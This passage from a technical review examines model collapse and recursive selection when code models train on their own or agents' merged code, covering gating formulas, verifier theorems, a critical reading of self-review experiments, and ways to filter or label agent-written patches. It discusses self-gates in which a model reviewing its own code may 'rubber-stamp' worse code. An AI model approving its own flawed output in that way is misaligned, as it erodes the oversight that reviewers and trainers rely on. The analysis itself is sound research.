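In all the calculations above, each generation throws away the data from earlier ones. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, asked what happens when developers keep the original data and add each model's output to it. They analysed linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. If synthetic data replace the old data, the error after n generations is

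$$E_n = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T - d - 1} \times n$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the amount of noise, $d$ the number of inputs and $T$ the number of examples added per generation. If the data accumulate, it is

$$E_n = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T - d - 1} \times \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{i^2} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T - d - 1} \times \frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

The noise from generation i affects only a fraction 1/i of the accumulated data, so it adds 1/i² times the starting value to the squared error. These terms have a finite sum, so the squared error never exceeds about 1.64 times its starting value. Part of the benefit comes from having more data each time, but if the training set grows at the same rate and contains only the latest model's output, the error still grows without limit, though slowly.

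| Generation | Replace | Replace with a growing set | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | about 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | about 5.2 | 1.63 |

*Error as a multiple of the first model's error.*

Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the same pattern in language models with 9 to 125 million parameters. Error rose with each generation when model output replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to it. An image model's error still rose slowly with accumulated data, and its pictures of faces lost details such as glasses.

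Later papers disagree about how reassuring this is, partly because they mean different things by collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers, including any rise in error, error that grows without limit, and the disappearance of rare data. They argue that completely replacing real data is unrealistic because developers keep adding both real and synthetic data to their datasets, but they regard the loss of rare data as a serious threat.

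In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) show that in a regression problem, even 1% synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model. This is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result, since an error can stay below a fixed limit and still stop falling. A developer who adds data to get a better model would still miss out on the expected improvement.

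Other results fall between the two. In *Collapse or Thrive?* (2024), Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues found that models degraded gradually when real and synthetic data accumulated but each model trained on a sample of fixed size. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation can prevent collapse even as the real share of the data approaches zero, provided that the samples are large enough and some standard statistical assumptions hold. It also constructs cases without those assumptions in which collapse comes arbitrarily quickly. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) traces collapse mainly to the new randomness in each round, and finds that generating more data each round can keep the error under control.

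The public record of merged pull requests accumulates, since new agent-written code doesn't delete old human work, but a training set drawn from that record may not. Developers have limited computing power, and some cap the number of pull requests from each repository, as Zhu and colleagues did. As agents add more pull requests to a busy repository, a random sample of fixed size contains fewer human ones. This is close to the fixed-size case that Kazdan and colleagues tested. A developer who uses only recent pull requests, to keep up with new versions of libraries, comes closer to replacing old data with new. However, most of these models leave out the new code that people are still writing.

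### Merging as a gate

So far, every piece of generated data has had the same chance of entering the next training set. Merged code has been through a gate, which is any rule that decides which generated code gets in. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, describe its effect with a simple formula. If a model writes code c with probability p(c), and reviewers accept it with probability r(c), its share of the accepted code is

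$$q(c) = \frac{p(c)\,r(c)}{Z}$$

where Z is the overall acceptance rate. If the next model reproduces the accepted code exactly, q becomes its p, and the process repeats. For two kinds of code, A and B, the ratio between their shares changes by the same factor every round:

$$\frac{\text{share of A after } t \text{ rounds}}{\text{share of B after } t \text{ rounds}} = \frac{\text{share of A at the start}}{\text{share of B at the start}} \times \left(\frac{r_A}{r_B}\right)^t$$

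A model can improve quickly by training on its accepted patches, even if reviewers accept many flawed ones. Suppose 60% of its patches are correct, and reviewers accept 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the flawed ones. Out of 100 patches, they accept 54 correct and 12 flawed ones, so 82% of the accepted patches are correct. If the model trained on them also gets 82% of its patches right, the same reviewing raises the correct share of accepted patches to 93% in the next round.

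Suppose half of the patches include explanatory comments, and reviewers accept 90% of those patches and 80% of the rest. This small advantage compounds with each round of training on accepted patches.

| Round | Correct patches | Patches with comments |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 50% |
| 1 | 82% | 53% |
| 2 | 93% | 56% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 64% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 76% |

In the second calculation, the comments' share reaches 76% whether or not they are useful. Reviewers may prefer them because they explain the code or only because they make it look careful.

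A developer also decides whether an agent's patch is worth submitting before reviewers decide whether to merge it and a trainer decides whether to keep it for training. If these decisions are independent, their acceptance rates multiply. If developers had the same slight preference for comments as reviewers, the share would reach 91% after ten rounds instead of 76%.

Selecting from a model's output can't add solutions that the model never writes. If the model's probability of writing a solution, p(c), is zero, then the probability of that solution appearing in the accepted output, q(c), is also zero. New solutions have to come from people, other models or variation in the model's own output.

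### How much does fresh human work help?

Human work slows this drift if it doesn't have the same trait as often. Let h be the human share of each training set, and $x_{\text{human}}$ the share of human patches with the trait. The share in the next training set is then

$$x_{t+1} = h\,x_{\text{human}} + (1-h)\,\frac{r_A x_t}{r_A x_t + r_B(1 - x_t)}$$

If half of the accepted patches are human, and half of those human patches have comments, the share of all accepted patches with comments settles near 53% instead of continuing to rise. Mixing in human patches also limits improvement. If only 60% of the human patches were correct, mixing them in equally would keep the overall correct share at 75%.

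| Human share of each round | Long-run share with comments | Long-run share of correct patches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 71% | 94% |
| 50% | 53% | 75% |
| 90% | 50% | 62% |

The 60% figure is only meant to simplify the comparison. If human patches were correct more often, adding them would limit improvement less.

The most important assumption in these examples is that each model reproduces its training data exactly, without making new mistakes or generalising beyond its examples. The calculations also assume constant acceptance rates and unlimited samples, so no pattern disappears by chance. They weight every patch equally, although long patches usually count for more in training, and they leave out the base model, which has its own tendencies from pretraining. They therefore show the direction of the effect and how it compounds, but not how many model generations it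 would take.

### What theorems on curated data prove

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out a more general version of this process. They had in mind image generators that offer several pictures for each request, from which the user keeps one. In their model, a user sees K outputs and chooses output x with a probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where r(x) is now a reward that measures how much people like it. As K grows, the distribution in the next round approaches

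$$p_{t+1}(x) = \frac{p_t(x)\,e^{r(x)}}{Z}$$

This is the gate formula with $e^{r(x)}$ in place of the chance of acceptance. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if each model trains only on chosen outputs, the average of $e^{r(x)}$ rises towards its maximum and the differences in reward between outputs disappear, so the model eventually produces only outputs with the highest reward the first model could reach.

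Those top outputs keep their original proportions relative to one another, so two correct fixes that reviewers liked equally would both survive in theory. In practice, one could still disappear by chance, because the proof assumes unlimited data and models that can represent any distribution. It also assumes that the reward has an upper limit and that people's preferences never change.

Ferbach and colleagues then added a fixed set of reference data, such as real images, to every round. The average reward still ends up higher than in the reference data. They also prove a limit on how far the model can move from those data, provided that chosen outputs make up less than 1/K of the training set, where K is the number of outputs to choose from. With four outputs, the share must be below 25%. A model trained on a larger share might also stay close, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

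The experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. In each round, the model generated 50,000 images and a simulated user kept 2,500. When the reward favored airplanes, the model produced almost nothing else within ten rounds. In another test, the reward was how confidently a classifier recognised each image, whatever its class. The class proportions still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. When two thirds of the training data were real, the proportions stayed roughly equal, and the reward rose before levelling off.

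The confidence experiment is probably more relevant to software, since reviewers and tests can also favor traits that nobody intended to select for. For example, attempts that pass the tests come disproportionately from easy tasks.

A model's output narrows most when all its training data is selected by the same preference. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, prove that when several different reward functions select the data, a model can settle on a stable mixture of outputs that each of them favors, even without real data. Software has some of this variety because thousands of projects have different rules, but it has less if they all use the same style checkers and review agents.

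Fresh data may not protect a model if someone deliberately manipulates which outputs are chosen for training. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), adding a limited amount of real data moved an image model's output closer to the real data but did not protect the model from this manipulation.

### What can an imperfect verifier do?

Correctness differs from taste in that a compiler, a test suite or a careful reviewer can at least partly check it. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, asked how accurate such a verifier has to be. In their main theorem, a model assigns one of two labels to each example and gets a share p wrong. The verifier keeps correct labels with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ. A new classifier then learns from what is left. The outcome depends on whether p is above or below a breakdown point:

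$$p_\star = \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\phi}$$

With unlimited data, the new classifier reaches 100% accuracy if the original model's error rate, p, is below the breakdown point, and 0% if p is above it. This means correct labels must outnumber wrong ones after filtering. If a verifier keeps 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones, the breakdown point is 0.75, so the original model can be wrong almost three quarters of the time. Without a verifier, the breakdown point is 0.5.

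For the same acceptance rates, the gate formula gave a much less dramatic result, with 82% correct after one round. A model that copies its training data exactly also reproduces the remaining flaws, while Feng and colleagues' simple classifier can follow the majority and ignore them. Code models are probably in between. They can learn a general rule from many examples and disregard a few exceptions, but they may treat a mistake as a rule if agents make it repeatedly. The theorem also assumes that the verifier judges each example independently and that there are only two possible labels, whereas a patch can be wrong in many ways.

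Feng and colleagues tested the idea on a small model that calculates eigenvalues, characteristic numbers of a matrix, and found that it often produced a good answer but failed to rank it first. The model generated 50 candidate answers for each matrix. At least one was within 1% of the true value in 60.4% of cases, but the top-ranked answer was that close in only 19.2%.

They then trained new models on up to 10 million generated answers. Without verification, the new model was worse than the original, which had trained on only 200,000 real examples. A perfect verifier nearly doubled the accuracy. The new model matched the original at a breakdown point of about 0.65, which corresponds to a verifier that keeps every right answer and about 54% of the wrong ones.

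A more capable model isn't always a better verifier. In a news-summary experiment, Feng and colleagues had Llama-3 choose among summaries written by Llama-2. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but its choices were about as useful for training as random ones. Llama-2 did better when it chose from its own summaries, probably because it picked articles that were easy to learn from. It also got some new information, because the pool included articles it hadn't trained on. By analogy, a strong coding model won't necessarily be a good judge of another model's pull requests.

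With a weak verifier, collecting more data can also backfire. In one simulation, about 10,000 selected examples gave better results than a larger number.

Feng and colleagues mostly studied a single round. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) studies linear regression over many rounds, using a possibly biased verifier to filter the data. Filtering can improve the model at first, depending on the sample size and the verifier's bias and strictness. In the long run, the model converges to the verifier's estimate of the truth. A biased verifier can therefore help a weak model for a while but later keep it from improving.

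### Collapse and recursive selection

People often confuse two processes that the theory describes, collapse and recursive selection. In collapse, a model loses variety and accuracy because of chance and errors in fitting the data. In recursive selection, it drifts towards whatever the gate rewards. Selection can also reduce variety, as with the airplanes, but it does so in a consistent direction and can make the model more accurate at the same time.

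| | Collapse | Recursive selection |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Random sampling and imperfect learning | Unequal chances of acceptance |
| Typical loss | Rare patterns, whether good or bad | Patterns that the gate disfavors, even if common |
| Effect of larger samples | Slower | Little or none |
| Effect of fresh human data | Slower or limited | Limited, whether the drift is good or bad |

Compilers and existing tests come closest to the fixed gate in these theorems. They are external gates because they apply the same rule whichever model wrote the code. They also favor correct code over some kinds of flawed code, so improvement is more plausible for tested behavior than for qualities such as readability or sound design. But even this gate changes over time, because agents now write tests too.

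Human review is more like the comment example. Reviewers catch errors, but their decisions also depend on other things, such as the kind of change. For example, agents' documentation changes have a bigger relative advantage in merge rates than the comments had. That advantage won't compound in the same way, because people decide which tasks to give an agent. A habit within the code, such as adding comments or extra checks, is more likely to carry over from one model to the next.

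The assumption of exact copying fits supervised fine-tuning and mid-training best. It fits reinforcement learning based on tests less well, because merging determines which tasks are available, and the tests then apply a second filter to the model's own attempts.

Automated review, which is already common, may break the assumption that acceptance rates stay the same. If the model in training is also the reviewer, the gate is a self-gate, and r(c) can change whenever p(c) does. Song, Cai and Zhao point out that if the gate comes to accept everything the model writes, the model is training on its own unfiltered output.

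## What happened when code models were trained repeatedly on their own code?

In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song and colleagues also ran the loop that their gate formula describes. Four small code models wrote programs, a gate selected some of them, and each model trained on the selection before writing the next batch. All four got much worse at programming, regardless of which gate was used. The cause is less clear, and the results only weakly support the paper's main conclusion that such a loop needs checks from outside the model.

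### The loop and its gates

The models were SantaCoder (1.1 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, StarCoder2-3B and Code Llama-7B, all from 2023 or 2024. In each of five rounds, the current model answered prompts from a fixed pool, the gate selected 5,000 of the resulting programs, and the model trained on them for 3,000 steps with SFT. Runs of the same model differed only in the gate.

One set of runs had no gate. The others used one of four:

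- **Compilation (external).** Python's `compile()` command has to accept the program. It checks the syntax without running the code, so Django's validator would pass with either `$` or `\Z` in its pattern.
- **Quality rules (external).** The program needs at least 50 tokens and a repetition rate of no more than 0.3. A correct function that takes only 20 tokens fails.
- **Perplexity (self-gate).** The model calculates how predictable it finds each of its own programs, and the most predictable quarter goes into training.
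- **Self-scoring (self-gate).** The model judges each of its programs as "good" or "bad", and the quarter with the highest scores goes into training.

The perplexity of a program with $n$ tokens is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid q, x_{<i})\right)$$

where $q$ is the task. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is about 1.11, and if it gives every token 0.5, the perplexity is 2. The gate therefore prefers code that follows the model's habits, whether or not it works. The self-scoring gate uses $\log p(\text{good}) - \log p(\text{bad})$. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 give a score of about 0.69.

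Song and colleagues call the two external gates "human gates", although nobody reviewed the code. They explain in an appendix that the gates are automatic stand-ins for part of a reviewer's work.

The two kinds of gate also differ in how much they reject. With an external gate, the model kept writing programs until 5,000 had passed. In one run this took 5,593 attempts, so the gate rejected about one in ten. With a self-gate, the model wrote 20,000 programs and the gate rejected three quarters of them. Comparing external gates with self-gates therefore also means comparing light selection with heavy selection.

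### Which gate did best?

The main test was HumanEval+, which has 164 short Python problems. The table shows how many each model solved before the loop and after five rounds.

| Model | Before | No gate | Compilation | Quality rules | Perplexity | Self-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 28 | 12 | 13 | 10 | 10 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 61 | 7 | 16 | 14 | 14 | 20 |
| StarCoder2 | 45 | 17 | 14 | 15 | 14 | 20 |
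| Code Llama | 47 | 22 | 28 | 18 | 22 | 26 |

Qwen2.5-Coder fell the most. It originally solved 37.2% of the problems, but this dropped to 4.3% without a gate, 9.8% with a compilation gate and 12.2% with self-scoring. SantaCoder with self-scoring lost the least, 39% of its original score.

Song and colleagues conclude that models collapse fastest without review, that external gates slow the collapse, and that self-gates may look good early but stop working later. Their final scores don't follow that order. Self-scoring did best for three of the four models, and StarCoder2 did better with no gate than with either external gate.

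The results on MBPP+, a set of introductory Python exercises, fit the conclusion no better.

| Model | Before | No gate | Compilation | Quality rules | Perplexity | Self-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 29.4% | 1.9% | 3.4% | 6.9% | 3.2% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 58.2% | 8.2% | 12.7% | 9.8% | 10.1% | 7.1% |
| StarCoder2 | 49.2% | 17.2% | 7.4% | 9.8% | 11.4% | 6.6% |
| Code Llama | 38.8% | 21.4% | 9.0% | 13.2% | 17.5% | 14.8% |

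StarCoder2 and Code Llama both had their highest final scores without a gate. The average final score across the four models was 12.2% without a gate and between 8.1% and 10.5% with one.

Each figure comes from a single run, and the scores vary widely from round to round, so these results don't establish that self-review works or that gates do harm. After four rounds, Qwen2.5-Coder solved 21 HumanEval+ problems without a gate, 22 with compilation and 14 with self-scoring. After five rounds, the numbers were 7, 16 and 20, so self-scoring had gone from the worst of the three to the best.

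Another experiment gives an idea of how large this variation is. Song and colleagues randomly reversed some of an external gate's decisions. The table shows how much of its starting score the model kept after five rounds.

| Decisions reversed | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0% | 21.2% |
| 5% | 4.1% | 10.6% |
| 10% | 17.6% | 11.7% |
| 20% | 25.7% | 4.9% |

On HumanEval, the gate that was wrong most often produced the best result. Song and colleagues interpret this as sensitivity to how well the gate is calibrated, but variation between runs would explain it just as well. If so, the small differences between gates in the other tables may also be noise.

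### What the compiler let through

The compilation gate improved the code that went into training. Song and colleagues ran samples of 500 programs and report that 34.6% passed in the fifth round without the gate, compared with 89.4% in the tenth round of a longer run with it. However, the pass rate includes programs that stopped with an import error, meaning Python couldn't load a package, or something in it, that the program tried to import. The results look different when these programs are counted separately.

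| Programs | Ran without error | Import error | Other error or timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate, round 1 | 6.2% | 49.2% | 44.6% |
| No gate, round 5 | 4.0% | 30.6% | 65.4% |
| Compilation, round 1 | 12.0% | 76.2% | 11.8% |
| Compilation, round 10 | 11.4% | 78.0% | 10.6% |

Imports usually come first in a file, so when one failed, Python stopped before it reached most of the code. Import errors arguably shouldn't count as failures, since the program might work on a computer with the right packages. But only about one program in nine is known to have run, and the sampling didn't check whether those gave the right answer. The gate seems to have removed mainly syntax errors, and it gave the model no information about which of the remaining programs were correct.

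### When self-review changes nothing

The theorem about self-gates concerns an extreme case. Suppose that the model reviews its own code and gives every program it is likely to write for a task $x$ the same chance of acceptance, $\kappa(x)$. The accepted programs then have the distribution

$$q(c \mid x) = \frac{p(c \mid x)\,\kappa(x)}{\sum_{c'} p(c' \mid x)\,\kappa(x)} = p(c \mid x)$$

because $\kappa(x)$ cancels. For example, if a model writes 60 correct programs and 40 flawed ones and accepts 80% of each, 48 correct and 32 flawed programs remain. The correct share is still 60%, so the next model learns from the same mixture as it would have without a gate.

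This calculation doesn't depend on who does the reviewing. A compiler also has no effect once everything the model writes compiles. The theorem therefore shows that a gate has to tell good programs from bad ones, but not that it has to be external. It also doesn't establish that a model that gates its own code will end up giving everything the same score. For that, Song and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that language models prefer text in their own style. They argue that as a model's output narrows, its preferences narrow too, and it accepts worse code with more confidence.

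They also prove that AI review can be safe if it stays close enough to a good external gate. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference between the two gates' acceptance probabilities for any program, and let $z_0$ be the smallest share of the model's output that the external gate accepts. If $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $z_0$, then

$$\sum_c \left| q_{\text{AI}}(c \mid x) - q_{\text{ext}}(c \mid x) \right| \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{z_0}$$

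With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $z_0 = 0.5$, the sum is at most 0.2, so the two accepted distributions differ in at most a tenth of their total probability. The guarantee weakens as the model deteriorates, because the external gate accepts less of the model's output and $z_0$ falls.

A third result describes how variety could shrink. It assumes that every round of training applies the same linear change to the spread of the model's programs in a numerical representation of code. If each round stretches the spread by a factor of 1.1 in one direction and shrinks it to 0.9 of its length in another, the ratio of the two variances grows about sevenfold in five rounds. Real training may not have the same linear effect every time, so this illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict its speed.

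Song and colleagues say that the self-scoring gate entered a "rubber-stamp" phase, in which its acceptance scores rose while the model's benchmark results fell. Higher scores alone don't weaken this gate, because it accepts the top-scoring 25% of programs in each round. If every score rises by the same amount, the gate accepts the same programs as before. The theorem applies only when the scores stop distinguishing between programs, and the pass rate is not evidence either way because it is fixed by design.

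SantaCoder's MBPP scores with self-scoring fit poorly with the appendix's description of a high early score followed by a sharp drop. Over five rounds, they were 7.7%, 9.3%, 5.8%, 2.6% and 7.9%. The first is lower than SantaCoder's first-round score with any other gate or with none, and the last is almost the same as the first. The HumanEval+ results fit the description better at first, with the number of solved problems falling from 18 to 10 over four rounds, but it recovered to 17 in the fifth. Self-review may well end up approving almost any code in a longer loop, but these scores are weak evidence that it did so here.

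### How much damage did the fine-tuning do?

Without a gate, much of the decline on HumanEval+ came in the first round, before any model had trained on code from a model that had already been trained on its own output.

| Model | Before | After round 1 | After round 5 | Share of the loss in round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 28 | 15 | 12 | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 61 | 43 | 7 | 33% |
| StarCoder2 | 45 | 27 | 17 | 64% |
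| Code Llama | 47 | 30 | 22 | 68% |

Qwen2.5-Coder looks like an exception here, but its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of harder competition problems, fell from 23.8% to 3.3% in the first round.

The gate formula predicts no change in this case, because a model already matches a large, unselected sample of its own output and so, on average, has nothing to learn from it. The damage must come from something the formula leaves out. A sample of 5,000 programs may be too small or too narrow, the way the model picks tokens may distort the programs, or the model may be training on them for too long.

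The training loss suggests that the last of these contributed. In the first round without a gate, SantaCoder's loss was about 0.06 per token. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, SantaCoder gave the tokens in its training programs a typical probability of about 94%. Such a low loss suggests that the model had nearly memorized the programs, or that they were very repetitive. Either could hurt its performance on new problems.

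Training the same models for 3,000 steps on 5,000 human-written programs would help separate these causes. If their scores also fell by a third or more, the cause would be the fine-tuning rather than the source of the code. Song and colleagues do not include this control.

The closest experiment replaces 5% of the training set (250 of 5,000 examples) with fresh, verified examples. After five rounds, the model had kept 36.4% of its starting score without a gate, 24.7% with a gate described as filtering by execution, and 18.0% with the same gate plus the fresh examples. The fresh examples didn't help, though 250 may be too few to matter and the difference could be noise. The gate can't have strictly tested whether programs run, because about a tenth of the accepted programs failed even by the generous measure that allows import errors.

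### Other recursive experiments

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) lists model collapse as one of nine pitfalls in security research that uses language models. To demonstrate it, the researchers repeatedly trained a code model on its own output. Perplexity rose over the generations, and training became unstable. This supports the finding that an unanchored training loop can damage a code model. But perplexity doesn't measure whether the model's programs work, so the result can't show how much programming ability the model lost.

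Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) ran an experiment on ordinary text with a baseline trained on human-written data, which Song and colleagues' study lacks. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, they first fine-tuned two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on Wikipedia articles written by people. For each later generation, they returned to the original pretrained model and fine-tuned it for one pass over the latest synthetic text, so the effects of extra training steps couldn't build up. Each synthetic text consisted of 256 tokens from a real article followed by the previous model's continuation.

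The researchers varied how the model chose each next token. It could sample from all tokens in proportion to their probabilities, sample from only the 50 most likely, search for the most probable continuation among several candidates (beam search), or always take the most likely token. The table gives perplexity on real articles, where lower is better.

| Training text | GPT-2 | SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|
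| Human text (the baseline) | 29.3 | 13.4 |
| Nine generations, all tokens | 58.6 | 14.8 |
| Nine generations, 50 most likely tokens | 48.4 | 19.0 |
| Nine generations, beam search | 78.1 | 88.9 |
| Nine generations, most likely token | 82.7 | 90.2 |

SmolLM2 hardly deteriorated over nine generations when it sampled from all the tokens, but its perplexity rose more than sixfold when it always chose the most likely one. GPT-2 got considerably worse under every method. The severity of collapse therefore depends heavily on the model and on settings unrelated to a gate, so the rate of decline in any single experiment, including the one on code, may not be typical.

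Drayson and colleagues also mixed human and synthetic text without labeling which was which, then used a detector to select more of the text that was likely written by humans. This prevented collapse when the mixture contained enough human writing. The detectors that Xu and colleagues tested on code would be much less reliable for this purpose, especially on short patches.

### Why training with tests can improve a model

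Models have also improved by training on their own attempts, as in Wei and colleagues' self-play and the reinforcement learning with real tests in *SWE-Master*. Song and colleagues acknowledge that methods based on running code have worked. They name CodeRL and RLEF, which use test or execution feedback, and SelfCodeAlign, which validates a model's own examples by running them before training the model on them.

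One reason for the difference is how well each gate separates correct programs from wrong ones. Suppose a model writes 100 programs and gets 37 right, close to Qwen2.5-Coder's original rate on HumanEval+. Assume every correct program passes both gates, 90% of the wrong ones compile, and 5% of the wrong ones pass the tests.

| Gate | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Correct share |
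|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 63 | 37% |
| Compilation | 37 | 57 | 39% |
| Tests | 37 | 3 | 92% |

Filtering by compilation leaves more wrong programs than correct ones, so by the rule that Feng and colleagues proved for simple classifiers, the next model would learn the wrong answers. Correct programs far outnumber wrong ones after filtering with tests, so by the same rule the model would learn the correct answers. The acceptance rates in this example are invented, but the difference between the two filters would be similar for any model that has learned a language's syntax better than how to solve problems.

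Reinforcement learning also uses the failed attempts. SFT makes accepted programs more likely but doesn't directly make rejected ones less likely, while a method such as GRPO makes a failed attempt less likely if another attempt at the same task succeeded. In reinforcement learning, the model also generates new attempts as it changes, instead of training for thousands of steps on one old batch.

The training method may matter as much as the tests. Pan and colleagues' 32B model got worse after SFT on data that included its own successful trajectories, so an external check may not be enough if the model is only trained to imitate whatever passed.

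The successful cases also have limits. They used larger models, mostly of 32 billion parameters, and measured progress within one training run, so they don't show what happens when each new model in a series learns from code that earlier ones wrote. The tests that provided the rewards were mostly written by people for real projects, so they added information that the model didn't have.

### From short functions to merged pull requests

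Training on merged pull requests resembles the failed loop in that SFT and mid-training imitate accepted code. Most other conditions are less severe. Song and colleagues' models trained on 5,000 of their own latest programs in each round, while a set of merged pull requests can contain millions of patches by people and by several companies' agents. Current agents also solve a much larger share of their tasks than these four models did, so a gate has fewer wrong answers to remove.

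The tasks are different too. In the benchmarks, the model writes a short function to fit a description, and tests usually catch failures. A patch has to fit into a large project, and it may have flaws that no benchmark measures, such as duplicated code or a poorly placed change. A model trained repeatedly on accepted patches could keep its resolve rate and still get worse in these ways.

The experiment on code shows that removing invalid programs isn't enough. If a project's merge process is not much stricter than the compilation check, its merged patches will look clean but still contain many of the agent's errors.

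The theorem on self-review applies similarly to review agents. A review agent from another company isn't strictly a self-gate, because its parameters don't change with those of the model that wrote the code. But if it approves nearly everything a particular coding agent submits, its approval gives a trainer almost no information about which of those patches are worth learning from.

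## What can the builder of a training set do about agent-written code?

The simplest way to keep agents' work out of a training set is to exclude recent code. GitHub records the merge date of every pull request, so a date cut-off needs neither signatures nor a detector. The right date depends on what the builder wants to avoid.

| Latest code included | What this mostly avoids | What can remain |
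|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | Code by language models | Very little |
| December 2024 | The agents that spread in 2025 | Code from chatbots and autocomplete tools |
| August 2025 | Agents' work after that month | The first months of widespread agent use |

The first date comes from *Agent or Human?* (2026), which treats March 2020 to June 2021 as the period before language models. December 2024 is less safe than it looks, because Daniotti and colleagues estimate that AI was already writing a good deal of developers' code by then.

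### A crawl from August 2025

The third date is 7 August 2025, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, completed the crawl for *The Stack v3* (2026). This public collection contains source code from 224 million GitHub repositories. The training edition has 4.9 trillion tokens, up from about 550 billion in the previous version, and covers roughly two more years of code. It holds files, not pull requests. The crawler took one snapshot of each repository, without its history, issues or discussions.

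Hugging Face removed files from this edition if they had very long lines, few letters, large blocks of encoded data, or a marker of automatic generation in their first five lines. Such markers usually come from programs that write code by fixed rules, for example to convert a data format into classes. None of the listed filters is meant to find code written by language models. The full edition also has a field for auto-generated files, but Hugging Face warns that the field may be unreliable. *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, points out that a 2025 crawl contains a substantial amount of code that models wrote or helped to write, but gives no estimate.

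A builder could search the full edition for file names such as `CLAUDE.md` to find projects that had probably used an agent, because it lists the path of every file in each repository, even where it omits the contents. It also gives the identifier of the commit that the crawler downloaded, which a builder could use to look up the project's history on GitHub and search for signed commits.

A date cut-off is harder to apply to files than to pull requests. If someone changed one line of a ten-year-old file in 2025, a rule based on the last change would discard the whole file.

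### What a cut-off costs

A model trained only on older code doesn't learn about newer libraries, language versions and security practices, and model developers seem unwilling to accept that. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, the training data for Anthropic's current models run to June 2026. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra uses data up to September 2025 for pretraining and up to May 2026 for later training. These dates cover all kinds of data, so they don't show how much recent code the models learned from.

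Old tasks also have a drawback in reinforcement learning, because the model may have seen their solutions in pretraining. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites an experiment in which models had to name the faulty file from the text of an issue alone. They were right for up to 76% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, but for at most 53% in other repositories. A builder who uses only tasks from before 2022 avoids agent-written code but probably rewards memorized solutions more often.

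### What a weak filter leaves behind

The alternative is to use recent code, remove the agents' patches and treat the rest as human. This works only if the filter finds nearly all of the agents' patches. Searching for Claude Code's bot account found only 3.3% of the commits that Khosravani and Mockus could link to Claude Code in one snapshot, and 4.0% in the next.

Suppose a builder has 100,000 recent patches, of which agents wrote 20,000. A filter that finds 3.3% of those, and never removes a human patch by mistake, takes out 660. The "human" set then has 99,340 patches, and agents wrote 19,340 of them, or 19.5%. In general, if agents wrote a share $a$ of the patches and the filter finds a share $r$ of those, the share left is

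$$\frac{a(1-r)}{1-ar}$$

| Agent patches found | Agents' share of the "human" set |
|---|---|
| 3.3% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 11.1% |
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 99% | 0.2% |

To get below 1%, the filter would have to find about 96% of the agents' patches.

A contaminated "human" set also distorts comparisons. If a researcher trained one model on this set and another only on agents' patches, the comparison would understate the effect of any difference between human and agent code by about a fifth, assuming that the effect grows in proportion to the agents' share.

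Agent-written pull requests have already been mistaken for human ones on a small scale. AIDev, the collection by Li and colleagues, includes a sample of human pull requests for comparison with the agents' work. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* reports that a manual reading of some of these found ones created by automated agents. The researchers searched the descriptions for names such as Copilot and Devin, checked the matches by hand, and removed 1,044 pull requests from the sample in all. This kind of search misses agent-written pull requests whose descriptions don't name an agent.

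### Labelling instead of deleting

A builder can keep the agents' patches and record what is known about who wrote each one. The label should include the evidence as well as the conclusion, so that others can revise it when they learn about a new signature. Below are possible labels for the three pull requests from the earlier test of SWE-RL's filter, plus an old one.

| Pull request | Evidence | Label |
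|---|---|---|
| From `copilot-swe-agent[bot]` | Bot account | Agent, high confidence |
| Metta-AI/metta 1688 | Signature in the description | Agent took part, its share of the code unknown |
| Username fix with the signature off, in a project with a `CLAUDE.md` file | The project has used an agent | Unknown |
| Any merged before mid-2021 | Date | Human or conventional bot, high confidence |

The third label matters most. A filter that only removes known agents would count this patch as human, although the evidence doesn't support that.

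The builder can use a detector's result as part of the evidence by converting it into a probability. If agents wrote 10% of a project's patches, and the detector performs as Xu and colleagues' did on lightly edited files, there is a 56% chance that an agent wrote a flagged patch. If the detector doesn't flag a patch, the probability barely changes from 10%.

Labels give a trainer several options besides deletion. One is to give agents' patches less weight in the loss:

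$$L = -\sum_i w_i \sum_t \log p(y_{i,t} \mid x_i, y_{i,<t})$$

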